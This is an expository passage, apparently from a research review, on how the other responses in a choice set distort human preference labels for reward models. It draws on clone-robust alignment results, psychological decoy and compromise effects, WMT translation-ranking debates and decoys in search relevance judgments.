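The failure that Xu and colleagues found therefore applies to best-of-K choice but not to InstructGPT's method. It does apply to the 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, who trained on best-of-four choices with Luce's rule and drew the four options from a single model. Nobody has checked how their raters' votes split, so we don't know whether it did any harm there.

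Xu and colleagues close by suggesting that converting a choice from a larger set into several pairwise choices might give more robust results. Converting best-of-three choices would not help in this example. A rater who picks y3 supplies two comparisons, y3 over y1 and y3 over y2. A rater who picks y2 supplies no comparison between y1 and y3, despite having a clear preference between them. Out of 100 raters, 40 record a win for y3 over y1 and 30 record a loss, so v is again 4/3. The exact answer requires knowing how raters rank the responses they didn't pick, which they don't report when they name only a favourite.

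This matters for best-of-four datasets such as Community Alignment. That dataset's opening responses were deliberately varied, though, so they should include fewer near-duplicates than four ordinary samples from one model.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

The Bradley–Terry model did well in the example because a single weight for each response could reproduce every pair frequency. When no set of weights can reproduce the raters' disagreements, the fitted scores are a compromise, and near-duplicate responses can change those scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard training on pairs has this weakness.

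The proof builds on the Borda count, the counting rule in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour example. With unlimited data and a separate score for every response, the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Adding a near-duplicate changes the mix of rivals. Procaccia and colleagues' example has three responses and three groups of raters, with some randomness in each group's answers. The largest group, 40% of raters, tends to prefer a to b and b to c. Another 30% favour the order c, a, b, and the remaining 30% favour b, c, a. Across all raters, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time.

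| Response | Average chance of beating a rival | After adding an exact copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 54% | 51% |
| b | 50% | 55% |
| c | 46% | 47% |

Adding the copy moves the highest score from a to b. The raters' preferences are unchanged, and a still beats b 64% of the time, but b does well against c, and b's wins over c now count twice. As in the colour example, the shift comes from which responses are in the pool, regardless of how many a rater sees at once.

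Procaccia and colleagues also tried this on text. They had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average score, but one trained on a dataset with extra near-duplicates gave art the highest.

Their remedy weights each response by its uniqueness. The method represents every response as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and measures how much of the space is closer to that point than to any other. Two near-copies split roughly the region that one would have had alone. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. With this weighting, adding the near-duplicates in the Paris test left the average scores for the three topics roughly unchanged.

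The remedy depends on how the developer measures similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that the developer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide when two responses count as close. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but real datasets often use each response only once. Procaccia and colleagues designed the Paris test to show that the problem can occur, and they leave open how common near-duplicates are in practice.

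### What larger sets can reveal

Larger choice sets also contain information that separate pairs lack. In the pet example, every pair is a tie: "dog" against "cat", "dog" against "feline", and "cat" against "feline". A developer could not tell from these ties that the same people like "cat" and "feline". The three-way choices show this, because "dog" gets 50% and each synonym gets 25%. These choices would help a model that allowed for similar responses, even though they lead to errors under Luce's rule.

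Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved a general version of this for a model in which each response's appeal follows a bell curve and the appeal of similar responses can rise and fall together. Infinitely many patterns of correlation fit any given set of pair frequencies, but best-of-three choices determine which one is correct. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that, when a population contains several types of rater, identifying the types requires rankings of three or more responses. Halpern and colleagues describe work in which two pairwise comparisons from the same person were enough, under certain assumptions about raters. Both approaches link several judgments to one person, and splitting a ranking into anonymous pairs removes that link.

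Modelling these correlations has so far brought little practical gain. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether a person's ranking of four items could help predict which of two others that person would prefer. On artificial data with strong correlations, the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, and a standard model that assumes IIA was right 50% of the time. On real data about sushi, jokes and films, the two models' accuracy never differed by more than two percentage points. The correlations mattered more for choosing a two-item sushi menu. The standard model picked two kinds of tuna, while the correlated model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to different people.

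*MoPLEx* (2026) instead fits several Plackett–Luce models at once, so that each can represent a different set of preferences. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, this method predicted rankings better than a single Plackett–Luce model and better than a version that first converted the rankings into pairs.

Best-of-K choices can also train a language model well with Luce's rule unmodified. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such choices, and its answers beat a reference model's 48% of the time on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following. The figure was 40% after Direct Preference Optimization on single pairs and 38% after the same method on all the pairs implied by a ranking of the top two responses. Adjusting for answer length almost erased the lead over single pairs, but not the lead over the implied pairs. These results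 don't contradict Xu and colleagues, because one automated reward model supplied every label, so there was no second group of raters and no majority whose vote could split.

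## What does psychology predict when a weak or extreme response is added?

Since the 1970s, psychologists and marketing researchers have studied *context effects*, in which an added option changes how people judge the options already there. Most of their experiments used products or gambles, but their theories also predict which way a weak or extreme response should shift a rater's preferences.

Suppose raters compare two new answers about the wine stain and care only about accuracy and brevity, each scored out of ten. A is now the longer answer, with 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, or (9, 4). B is a quick tip that scores (6, 8). Raters have to trade accuracy against brevity, and half prefer A and half prefer B.

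### Attraction, compromise and similarity

An added answer that scores (8, 3) is less accurate and longer than A, so nobody has a reason to prefer it to A, but it is still more accurate than B. This makes it a *decoy*, an option clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option it resembles. This *attraction effect* should move raters from B to A. Raters with fixed values could not become more likely to choose A, because an added option can only take choices away from the existing options or leave their shares unchanged.

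An exhaustive answer that scores (10, 1) could replace the decoy. It would be more accurate than A but much longer, so A would lie between the other two answers in both accuracy and length. Itamar Simonson's 1989 *compromise effect*, in which people favour a middle option, should also move raters towards A.

Adding a near-copy of A should help B instead. Under the *similarity effect*, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, a new option takes more choices from the option it resembles than from the others. Raters with fixed values can produce this effect without changing how often they rank A above B, as the cat lovers did with "cat" and "feline".

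All three effects conflict with the idea that each option has a fixed strength, regardless of the other options. Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, show why for the attraction effect, where people choose between A, B and a decoy that resembles one of them. People choose A more often when the decoy resembles A than when it resembles B, which a model with fixed strengths can explain only if A's decoy is weaker than B's. But they also choose B more often when the decoy resembles B, which requires B's decoy to be the weaker one, so no set of fixed strengths fits both results.

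### Range and contrast

One explanation for these effects starts from the psychologist Allen Parducci's argument that people judge a quantity partly by where it falls in the range they have in mind. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates this with buckets of water. A tepid bucket and a warm one will seem more alike to someone who has just felt a hot one than to someone who has not.

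A *range-normalisation model* applies this idea to each attribute. It divides the difference between two responses by the range of scores in the choice set:

advantage = difference / (highest score − lowest score)

When raters see only A and B, the range of each attribute is the difference between the two answers, which is 3 for accuracy and 4 for brevity. A's advantage on accuracy is therefore 3/3 = 1, and B's advantage on brevity is 4/4 = 1. If raters give both attributes equal weight, A and B tie.

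Adding a long, wrong answer that scores (1, 1) widens the accuracy range to 8 (from 1 to 9) and the brevity range to 7 (from 1 to 8). The gap in accuracy between 6 and 9 looks small next to an answer with an accuracy of 1. A's advantage on accuracy shrinks to 3/8 and B's on brevity to 4/7, so B leads.

| Response added | Scores | A's advantage on accuracy | B's advantage on brevity | Who gains in the model |
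|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3/3 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | Tie |
| Decoy | (8, 3) | 3/3 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 | A |
| Exhaustive answer | (10, 1) | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/7 = 0.57 | A |
| Copy of A | (9, 4) | 3/3 = 1.00 | 4/4 = 1.00 | Tie |
| Useless answer | (1, 1) | 3/8 = 0.38 | 4/7 = 0.57 | B |

The model predicts the attraction and compromise effects because the decoy and the exhaustive answer mainly widen the range of brevity, where A is weak. It also predicts a shift when the useless answer is added, even though that answer isn't a decoy, since both A and B are clearly better than it. The copy changes neither range, so in this model it can only take some of A's first choices.

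The model is too simple to take literally. When a set holds just two responses and each is better on one dimension, the difference on each dimension equals the full range, so the model always predicts a tie, even between (9, 4) and (8.9, 8). Raters presumably also notice that 0.1 is a small difference, in which case the shifts should be smaller than the table suggests.

An experiment can separate a change in judgment from a splitting of choices by removing the third option before people choose. In *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, people looked at three gambles for eight seconds. One gamble then disappeared, and they had two seconds to choose between the other two. When the third option, or decoy, disappeared, it could no longer take choices from the others, so it could affect the result only by changing how people valued them. Such experiments need to control for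 the difference in value between the two available options. According to the editors' assessment of *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, earlier studies of risky choices had confused this difference with the effect of the third option.

A *contrast effect* makes a response look better next to a worse one. *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) describes several ways this could happen. A quantity could look larger beside a smaller one, the same quantity could seem more desirable, or the whole option could seem more appealing. Raters would tend to compare the decoy (8, 3) with A, so contrast should help A more than B. The useless answer might make A and B look better by the same amount, and raters would then give both higher marks without changing their order.

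### Do the effects appear without numbers?

Most evidence for the attraction effect comes from experiments that gave people numbers for each option's attributes, whereas raters read prose without scores for accuracy or brevity. Frederick and colleagues listed the materials used in earlier studies and found that nearly all described every attribute with a number, such as a car's mileage and a rating of its ride. They knew of only five studies that reported the effect with more natural materials, and they could not replicate any of them.

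They then compared presenting options as numbers with presenting the same kinds of option in other ways. The table shows how many people chose the target, the option that the decoy resembles.

| Options | How people learned about quality or odds | Target chosen without decoy | Target chosen with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Shaded area of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
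| Televisions | Ratings | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photographs of the picture | 53% | 35% |
| Orange juice | Ratings | 26% | 56% |
| Orange juice | Ratings and descriptions | 14% | 26% |
| Restaurants | Descriptions | 47% | 49% |

The fall from 53% to 35% for televisions was not quite statistically significant. When the team repeated the study with 4,033 web users, the fall did not reappear, but the attraction effect for numerical ratings did.

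Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. They found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons in which people saw only numbers, and in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words. The remaining 27 studies presented at least one attribute without a number, often by letting people taste, touch or see it. None of these produced a significant attraction effect, and one produced a significant *repulsion effect*, in which the decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. Adding a product called Duck Fart Spring Water cut the share choosing an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%.

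The restaurant study is among the most similar to rating text. One restaurant had mediocre food and flawless service, and another had superb food and rude waiters. The decoy had somewhat worse food than the second restaurant and even worse service. In the original 1998 experiment, adding the decoy raised the second restaurant's share from 38% to 61%, but the analysis left out 18 people who chose the decoy. Frederick and colleagues included people who chose the decoy in their analysis and found almost no change.

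They got a similar result when they described orange juice in words, without ratings. With the decoy present, 22% chose the target. Without it, 26% did according to the published percentages, or 19% according to the published counts. Neither comparison shows a clear attraction effect. Short plot summaries of films gave no significant effect either. When *Grease 2* was added to a choice between *Grease* and *Speed*, the share choosing *Grease* fell from 44% to 36%.

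These studies rule out only large effects. The restaurant study had about 100 people in each group, so the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points either way. A true shift of 5 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

A larger set of experiments supports the same conclusion. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product. Only 11 attempts produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than they expected from the statistical power of their studies. They also found that meaningful verbal descriptions and pictures made the effect substantially smaller. A small effect in prose is therefore still possible.

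Hardly anyone chose the decoy gamble when a wheel showed the odds, so people apparently recognised it as inferior, yet it did not shift their choices. Other decoys might fail because people don't see that they are worse. Recognising a decoy is harder with text. A rater who doesn't know how to treat a wine stain may not notice that an answer scoring 8 for accuracy is worse than one scoring 9, and may even prefer it.

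### Effects with shapes, bottles and pie charts

The decoy effect can occur without numbers. In *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, people chose between gambles drawn as pie charts. With a decoy present, they chose the target 57% of the time, its competitor 41% of the time, and the decoy almost never. This conflicts with the result for Frederick and colleagues' wheels, although the pie-chart study had only 16 participants.

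Trueblood and colleagues repeatedly showed students three black rectangles and asked them to pick the one with the largest area. Two had equal areas but different shapes, one wide and one tall, and the third was a decoy, a slightly smaller version of one of them. The strongest decoy had the same long side as the rectangle it resembled, but its other side was shorter. Students picked the wide rectangle 56% of the time when this decoy resembled it and 45% of the time when the decoy resembled the tall one. Of the 49 students analyzed, 69% showed an attraction effect.

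Decoys that were smaller than the target only on its shorter side had the strongest effect. Those smaller on both sides had a weaker effect, and those smaller only on the longer side had no significant effect. Huber and colleagues had found the same pattern with consumer products. The range model explains part of this. An answer that scores (9, 3) stretches the range of brevity and helps A, while an answer that scores (8, 4) changes neither range and should have no effect. But the model predicts the same effect for (9, 3) and (8, 3), although the students responded more strongly to decoys like (9, 3).

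In the original wine stain example, the rambling answer was as long as the full-page answer but left out a step. This made it worse on completeness, the full-page answer's strength, and decoys of that kind had the weakest effect in these experiments.

Trueblood and colleagues also tested the similarity and compromise effects on new groups of students. The similarity effect was clear, and 69% of 62 students showed it. The compromise effect appeared in 66% of the 59 students analyzed but fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. Frederick and colleagues ran their own version of the attraction experiment with 179 people and found no attraction effect. Their version differed in several ways. For example, each person judged 40 sets rather than 720, and the rectangles stood on a common baseline.

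Brendl and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results that distinguishes attributes people perceive as amounts, such as length or volume, from attributes that differ in kind, such as colour or shape. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they can't compare colours this way. Two of the mechanisms behind contrast depend on comparing amounts, so the attraction effect should be stronger for attributes perceived as amounts.

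In one of their experiments, 1,456 people imagined buying olive oil. They chose between a large, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one, both full. Some also saw a decoy, a bottle of the same size and price as one of the others but with less oil in it. A large decoy raised the large bottle's share from 43% to 70%, and a small decoy raised the small bottle's share from 58% to 80%. The effect persisted with price tags and with the decoy separated from the bottle it resembled. In other experiments, with 6,005 adults and attributes such as colour and shape, decoys instead made the similar option less popular.

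Text has attributes of both sorts. A rater can easily see that one response is twice as long as another, and can count steps or sources. Tone and clarity are harder to quantify, and accuracy is easy to quantify only for raters who can spot the errors. If this explanation carries over to text, context effects should be strongest when raters compare length.

The attraction effect predicts that a good long answer would benefit from comparison with a rambling one, but repulsion could push raters the other way. Brendl and colleagues suggest that people may group similar options together, so that the faults of one count against the other. A rater who has struggled through a rambling answer might become impatient with long answers in general and mark down a good one. Psychology therefore does not settle whether a bad long answer would help or hurt a good one shown beside it.

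### When people rank every option

Most of these experiments asked people only for their favourite, so they are closer to best-of-K choice than to the rankings that InstructGPT's contractors produced. But in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank three options.

Their participants first estimated the monthly rent of 250 houses from photographs, seeing each house twice. In later sessions they saw three houses at a time, each with a new asking rent, and ranked them from best to worst value. One house was cheap and modest, another was expensive and attractive, and the third could fall anywhere on a ten-by-ten grid of price and quality. Participants earned bonuses for rankings that agreed with their own earlier estimates. The team analysed results from 189 people.

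Adding a third house changed how people ordered the other two. The attraction and compromise effects each shifted preferences by about 3 to 5 percentage points, but there was no significant similarity effect. A near-copy would not change the order of the other two houses if it only split first choices, though other researchers have also found weak or absent similarity effects.

Because people ranked all three houses, the team could also test a third option that was better than the other two. When the third house beat one of the original pair on both price and quality, people ranked the beaten house lower relative to the other. In the wine stain example, an excellent answer that scores (10, 5) should therefore hurt A more than B. The range model predicts the same, since A's advantage falls to 3/4 and B's stays at 1. So a strong response can distort the comparison between two others, just as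 a weak one can.

The effects varied widely between people. Those with a strong attraction effect tended to have a strong compromise effect too (correlation 0.72), but only 22% showed all three classic effects in the expected direction.

Dumbalska and colleagues also compared several explanations, and the range model fitted the rankings less well than an *adaptive gain model*. In this model, raters compare each score with the average for that attribute in the choice set, and they are most sensitive to differences near the average. Leaving out two adjustment terms, the value of a score is

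value = 1 / (1 + e^−((score − average) / s))

where a smaller s makes raters more sensitive to differences near the average and less sensitive to those far from it.

With only A and B, this model puts B slightly ahead if both attributes have equal weight, because the answers differ more on brevity than on accuracy. Adding the useless answer lowers both averages and increases B's lead. The lead nearly doubles when s is 1, grows by about a fifth when s is 2, and grows by only 8% when s is 3. Both models predict that the useless answer helps B, but the size of the shift depends on s, which would have to come from data on real raters.

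As in response rating, participants in the house experiment ranked every option. Unlike response raters, they saw a price in dollars for each option and a row of stars reminding them of their own earlier estimate of its quality, so they could compare quality as an amount. Douglas Wedell and Jonathan Pettibone studied ratings as well as choices in papers from 1996 and 2000, but they too described each option with numbers.

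InstructGPT's contractors had numbers of their own, since they marked each response from 1 to 7 before ranking the set. Frederick and colleagues tested three times whether numbers that people produce themselves bring back the attraction effect:

- For televisions shown in photographs, people who rated the pictures before choosing picked the target 41% of the time with a decoy and 34% without. People who rated the pictures after choosing showed no significant effect.
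- For gambles shown as wheels, estimating the odds first did not produce the effect.
- For orange juice described in words, rating the descriptions did not produce it either.

Marking responses first could therefore make raters more open to context effects, but the evidence is one positive result out of three.

### Larger sets and experienced judges

Laboratory experiments usually add one option to a pair, while a rater may see up to nine responses. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for the attraction effect in larger sets, using 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They inferred each shopper's options from the other wines sold in the same shop that day, and kept sets of 5 to 20 wines. They compared pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better reviews.

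When one wine of a pair was both cheaper and better reviewed than the average of the remaining wines, its share relative to the other rose by about one or two percentage points. The shift was larger when it beat more of the remaining wines individually. The data are observational, and the analysis adjusted for the average price and quality of each set but not for the shop. Shops with different stock may also have different customers, which may explain some of this small difference.

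The effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often. Devine and colleagues suggest that these shoppers rely on what they already know about a wine rather than on comparisons with the wines around it. By the same reasoning, a rater who knows the subject, or who has marked hundreds of similar responses, may be less influenced than a newcomer by the other responses in the set.

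## Do people who rank translations or documents show such effects?

Translation researchers were splitting rankings into pairs well before anyone trained a chat model that way. In the annual competition run by the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), research groups translate the same news texts by machine, and human judges decide which system does best. Until 2016, the official results came from judges who ranked five translations of a sentence at a time, so each ranking yielded ten pairs. As with InstructGPT, the aim was to collect comparisons faster. Researchers argued over the results for years, which makes WMT the closest precedent for the rankings that train reward models.

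### Five translations at a time

Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, re-analysed the 2010 judgments. Each judge saw a sentence, a human translation of it for reference, and five translations to rank, with ties allowed. The organisers drew the five at random from a pool containing the competing systems' translations and the same human translation, which they included to catch judges who were clicking at random. The human translation won or tied 96% of its comparisons.

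A system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. Bojar and colleagues pointed out that luck could affect this score, since a system would lose more often if it was compared with the human translation and less often if it was compared with a poor competitor. To check, they correlated each system's score with how often the human translation appeared in the same choice set. The correlation was −0.43 for English to German, +0.34 for Spanish to English, and −0.11 across all eight language pairs.

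A system loses more comparisons when its competitors are stronger, even if nobody's judgment changes. The German result could therefore occur without a context effect, in which an excellent translation makes the others seem worse.

Neither explanation accounts for a correlation of −0.43. The human translation was present in between 19% and 26% of each English–German system's rankings. A ranking gives a system four comparisons, only one of which can be with the human translation, so systems met it in about 4.8% to 6.5% of their comparisons. If meeting the human translation instead of another machine lowers the chance of a win or tie by 50 percentage points, this difference changes a system's score by less than one point, whereas the systems' scores differed by tens of points. A change in raters' judgment would also have had little effect on the scores, because the systems differed so little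 in how often they appeared with the human translation.

Chance is a more likely explanation. With 18 systems, two unrelated quantities will show a correlation of 0.43 or stronger, positive or negative, about 7% of the time. Across eight language pairs, the odds of finding at least one such correlation are roughly even. Chance would also explain why the Spanish correlation went the other way.

A better test would compare how often one system beats another when the human translation is among the five being ranked and when it isn't. WMT published its judgments, but neither Bojar and colleagues nor later critics reported this comparison. The test would still be weak, because judges always had the human translation on the screen as a reference.

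Bojar and colleagues also noticed that systems judged more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.56 for English to Czech. Judges could skip a task after looking at it, and the team wondered whether some preferred sets with an obviously bad translation because those are easier to rank. A reviewer suggested a pilot study that deliberately included a poor system, to see which tasks judges accept. The same pilot could have shown whether a poor translation changes the order of the others, but none of the follow-up papers discussed below reports such a pilot.

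### One pair judged in two ways

Two Czech systems, CU-Bojar and CU-Tecto, appeared together in 81 of the English–Czech rankings. CU-Bojar used standard statistical methods, while CU-Tecto analysed the grammar of each sentence and produced mostly grammatical Czech with some badly chosen words. Judges ranked CU-Tecto higher 37 times (45.7%) and CU-Bojar higher 29 times (35.8%), with 15 ties.

Bojar and colleagues then had six people compare the two systems directly, without the other translations, on the 63 sentences from those rankings. CU-Tecto won 118 of these comparisons and CU-Bojar won 125. In the other 135, people marked both translations as fine or both as wrong.

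Leaving out ties, CU-Tecto won 56% of the time in the five-way rankings and 49% in the direct comparisons. A shift of this size could matter to a reward model, but these data are not enough to show that it was real. With only 66 decisive rankings, the first figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Different people also judged the direct comparisons, and those six judges included each system's main author, who slightly favoured his own system. Without these two, CU-Bojar won the direct comparisons by 91 to 82.

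The six often disagreed with one another, too, and all gave the same answer for only 24% of the sentences. Bojar and colleagues concluded that even a direct comparison may not show which system is better, because people want different things from a translation.

They also found an example of how unreliable single rankings can be. Two systems had translated "It's not completely ideal" into the same Czech sentence. One judge placed the two copies second and fifth in one ranking, then fifth and fourth in another. Since both copies were in the same choice set each time, the other translations cannot explain why the judge separated them. The first copy's fall from second to fifth might be due to different competing translations, but it could also be random inconsistency, since the same judge ranked identical sentences differently.

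Longer sentences made judges less consistent. When Bojar and colleagues left out comparisons with the human translation, judges agreed reasonably well only on sentences of up to ten words, but half the sentences had 20 words or more. They recommended showing fewer translations at once, at least for longer sentences. A chatbot's answer is often many times longer than these sentences, so ranking several answers may be even harder.

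### Correcting for the opposition

WMT's critics then proposed several new scoring methods. In *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, Lopez (2012) pointed out that removing the human translation would not make the comparisons fair, because a system could still, by chance, be compared with the best machine systems more often than its competitors were. He examined 25 competitions from 2010 and 2011 and found cycles in 16 of them, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. He proposed ranking systems in the order that contradicted the fewest pairwise results. Across all 25 competitions, this left 396 contradictions, compared with 1,140 under the official scoring.

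Cycles can arise even when the choice set doesn't influence the judges. People with fixed values can produce a cycle when they disagree, as the three groups in Procaccia and colleagues' example did, and small samples can produce one by chance. Lopez did list taking pairs from larger rankings among the possible sources of error, and called for a pilot study to find out which sources mattered.

Koehn (2012), in *Simulating Human Judgment in Machine Translation Evaluation Campaigns*, tested a simpler correction called Expected Wins, which averages a system's win rates against each opponent so that every opponent counts equally. For example, a system might beat a weak opponent 60% of the time and a strong one 20% of the time. If three quarters of its comparisons are with the strong one, it wins only 30% overall, but its Expected Wins score is 40%.

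The correction made almost no difference. In simulated competitions between 15 systems with 10,000 pairwise judgments, the uncorrected method put 13.2% of pairs in the wrong order and Expected Wins 13.1%. With 50,000 judgments, both misordered 6.4%. When organisers draw opponents at random, differences in the strength of each system's opponents mostly average out.

Koehn wrote that it was "an open question" whether ranking five translations at once distorted the results. His simulation could not answer it, because it assumed pairwise invariance by giving each translation a quality that did not depend on the others in the set.

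The organisers dropped the human translation from the competition in 2012 because judges strongly preferred it, which penalised systems that were often compared with it. Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, called this draconian and argued for changing the statistical model instead. In their model, each system has an average ability, each of its translations is somewhat better or worse than that average, and judges perceive each translation's quality with some random error. A loss to an excellent system therefore lowers a good system's estimated ability only slightly.

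On the 2010 and 2011 data, the model was better than simpler methods at predicting judgments it had not been trained on. On the 2012 data, which had no human translations, two of the simpler methods did about as well. Correcting for the strength of opponents seems to help mainly when one competitor is far better than the rest.

Hopkins and May also explained how duplicates could inflate the original official score, which counted a tie as a success. Suppose A and B are equally good, and each wins a third of their comparisons and ties another third. Both then score 67%. If B's makers enter the same system twice, it always ties with its copy, so its score rises to 83%, the average of 67% and 100%, while A's stays at 67%. Bojar and colleagues had already recommended ignoring ties for this reason.

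Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014), in *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, adapted TrueSkill, a method Microsoft developed to rate players on Xbox Live. TrueSkill updates its estimates after each comparison, with larger changes when the result is surprising. It can treat a ranking of five translations as either ten separate pairs or a single contest. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted whether a judge would prefer the first translation, prefer the second or call a tie.

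| Pairs used for training | Trained on separate pairs | Trained on five-way contests |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| 1,600 | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| 6,400 | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The five-way version is at a disadvantage because its 400 pairs come from only 40 contests, and pairs from the same ranking give overlapping information. When Sakaguchi and colleagues instead used 400 contests for each version, the five-way version was right 49.2% of the time and the pairwise version 47.9%. The gap nearly closed with more data, and they concluded that WMT's practice of splitting rankings into pairs worked well.

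That conclusion is about how to analyse rankings that judges have already made. Every judgment in the experiment, including those used for testing, came from a judge looking at five translations. If the other three translations changed how judges compared two, both versions would have been fitted to the changed comparisons and would have scored higher on the test for predicting the same changes.

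### Scoring one translation at a time

In 2016, WMT tried direct assessment, in which judges see one translation at a time and score it from 0 to 100. Direct assessment replaced ranking as the main method the following year. Graham's slides on the trial, *Direct Assessment* (2016), gave two reasons for considering the change. The new scores correlated highly with the results of ranking, and collecting them took about two and a half hours of judges' time per system, compared with about eight for ranking.

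Knowles (2021) writes in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* that the organisers hoped scoring would avoid the known problem of systems gaining or losing from the strength of their opponents. Scores also indicate how close a system's output is to a perfect translation, while a ranking shows only which system is better.

The choice set may have affected judges despite the high correlation between the two methods, because the correlation is between averages over many sentences and random choice sets. If a translation is ranked too high in one choice set and too low in another, the errors can cancel in the system's average, but both comparisons are still distorted. Reward models are trained on individual comparisons, and choice sets that all come from one developer's models may not vary enough for such errors to cancel.

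Direct assessment did not make judgments fully independent, either. Judges scored translations in batches of about 100, and the organisers acknowledged that people adjust their use of the scale to the general quality of what they see. They tried to put the same mix of systems in every batch to average this out. If a judge becomes stricter after reading good translations, the order of two translations in different batches could change even though no one saw them side by side.

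The calculation of the final scores could have a similar effect. To correct for strict and lenient judges, WMT subtracts a judge's average mark from each mark and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely that judge's marks are spread. Knowles illustrates the problem with a translation that gets 50 in three small batches:

| Marks in the batch | Adjusted score for a mark of 50 |
|---|---|
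| 25, 50, 50, 75 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 | 0.39 |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | −0.39 |

The judge gives the translation the same mark each time, but its adjusted score is higher when the other translations in the batch are weaker. The problem grew after 2019, when WMT began showing some judges whole documents. Each document took up so much of a batch that many batches contained translations from only some of the systems.

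Knowles recalculated the results of 46 competitions from 2018 to 2020 as if the lowest-ranked system had never taken part. The order of the remaining systems changed in 18 of the 25 competitions that used whole documents, but in only 4 of the 21 that used separate sentences. Removing the highest-ranked system instead changed the order in 17 of the whole-document competitions and none of the separate-sentence ones. Many of these changes were small, such as two close systems trading places.

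This is the closest any of these papers comes to the reviewer's proposed pilot. But Knowles reused judges' existing marks, so all the changes come from the arithmetic. Judges who had never seen the worst system might have marked the others differently, and only new judgments could show whether they would.

### Decoys among search results

Researchers who study search engines also need people to judge whether documents are relevant to a topic. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested the attraction effect on this task in a controlled experiment. Online workers ranked three documents by relevance. Expert assessors had judged A relevant and B irrelevant. The third document was either C, which resembled B but matched the topic less well, or D, which was also irrelevant but resembled neither A nor B. Eickhoff built 150 such sets from web pages, medical articles and news stories,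 and showed the documents in random order.

Workers ranked B, an irrelevant document, first 35% of the time when the set included the decoy C, and 12% of the time when it included D instead. A came first most often in both conditions.

Workers with fixed values are unlikely to have produced this result. With C in the set, at least 35% of workers preferred B to A. If their values were fixed, the same would have been true with D in the set. But B came first only 12% of the time in that set, so D would have had to come first for at least another 23% of workers. D was as irrelevant as B, so it is hard to see why it would come first about twice as often.

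This is much stronger evidence of a context effect than anything from WMT, and it comes from people ranking ordinary text without numerical attributes. It is also surprising, because Frederick and colleagues found no clear attraction effect when they described restaurants or orange juice in words. One difference is that Eickhoff's workers were looking for a correct answer rather than choosing what they liked. Someone unsure what a topic covers might take the similarity between two documents as a hint that both are about it. A rater who doesn't know how to treat a wine stain could reason the same way if two of four answers recommend a hot iron.

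Workers always saw three documents, so the experiment does not show how often they would have preferred B to A if shown only those two. C may have raised B's standing, D may have lowered it, or both may have happened. Eickhoff also chose the decoys using a formula that scores how well a document's words match the topic, and workers may not always have agreed that C was worse than B.

Eickhoff then tested how such judgments affect a system trained on them. Workers who judged one document at a time agreed with the experts 79% of the time. Agreement was 71% when workers ranked three documents, one of them a decoy, and only the top-ranked document counted as relevant. Eickhoff used each set of labels to train a program to rank search results, and scored the program from 0 to 1 on how well it placed relevant documents near the top.

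| Documents | Labels from single documents | Labels from sets with a decoy | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Medical articles | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| News stories | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The drops for web pages and news were statistically significant, but they cannot be attributed entirely to the decoy because the two groups of workers did different tasks. Answering yes or no about one document may be easier than ranking three. The comparison did not include labels from sets of three without a decoy, which would have separated the effect of the decoy from the effect of the task.

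Another of Eickhoff's experiments tested whether people stick to an early judgment. Workers first guessed a document's relevance from its age, its length and a meaningless number. They then saw the text and could change their answer. Their final answers matched the experts' 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. InstructGPT's contractors gave responses marks before ranking them. If they stuck to those marks in the same way, a final ranking may partly depend on which responses the contractor had read when giving each mark.

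Decoys may have less effect on people who know the subject. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024), people who knew less about a topic tended to give higher usefulness ratings to the document that a decoy resembled. Devine and colleagues likewise found a weaker effect among frequent wine buyers.

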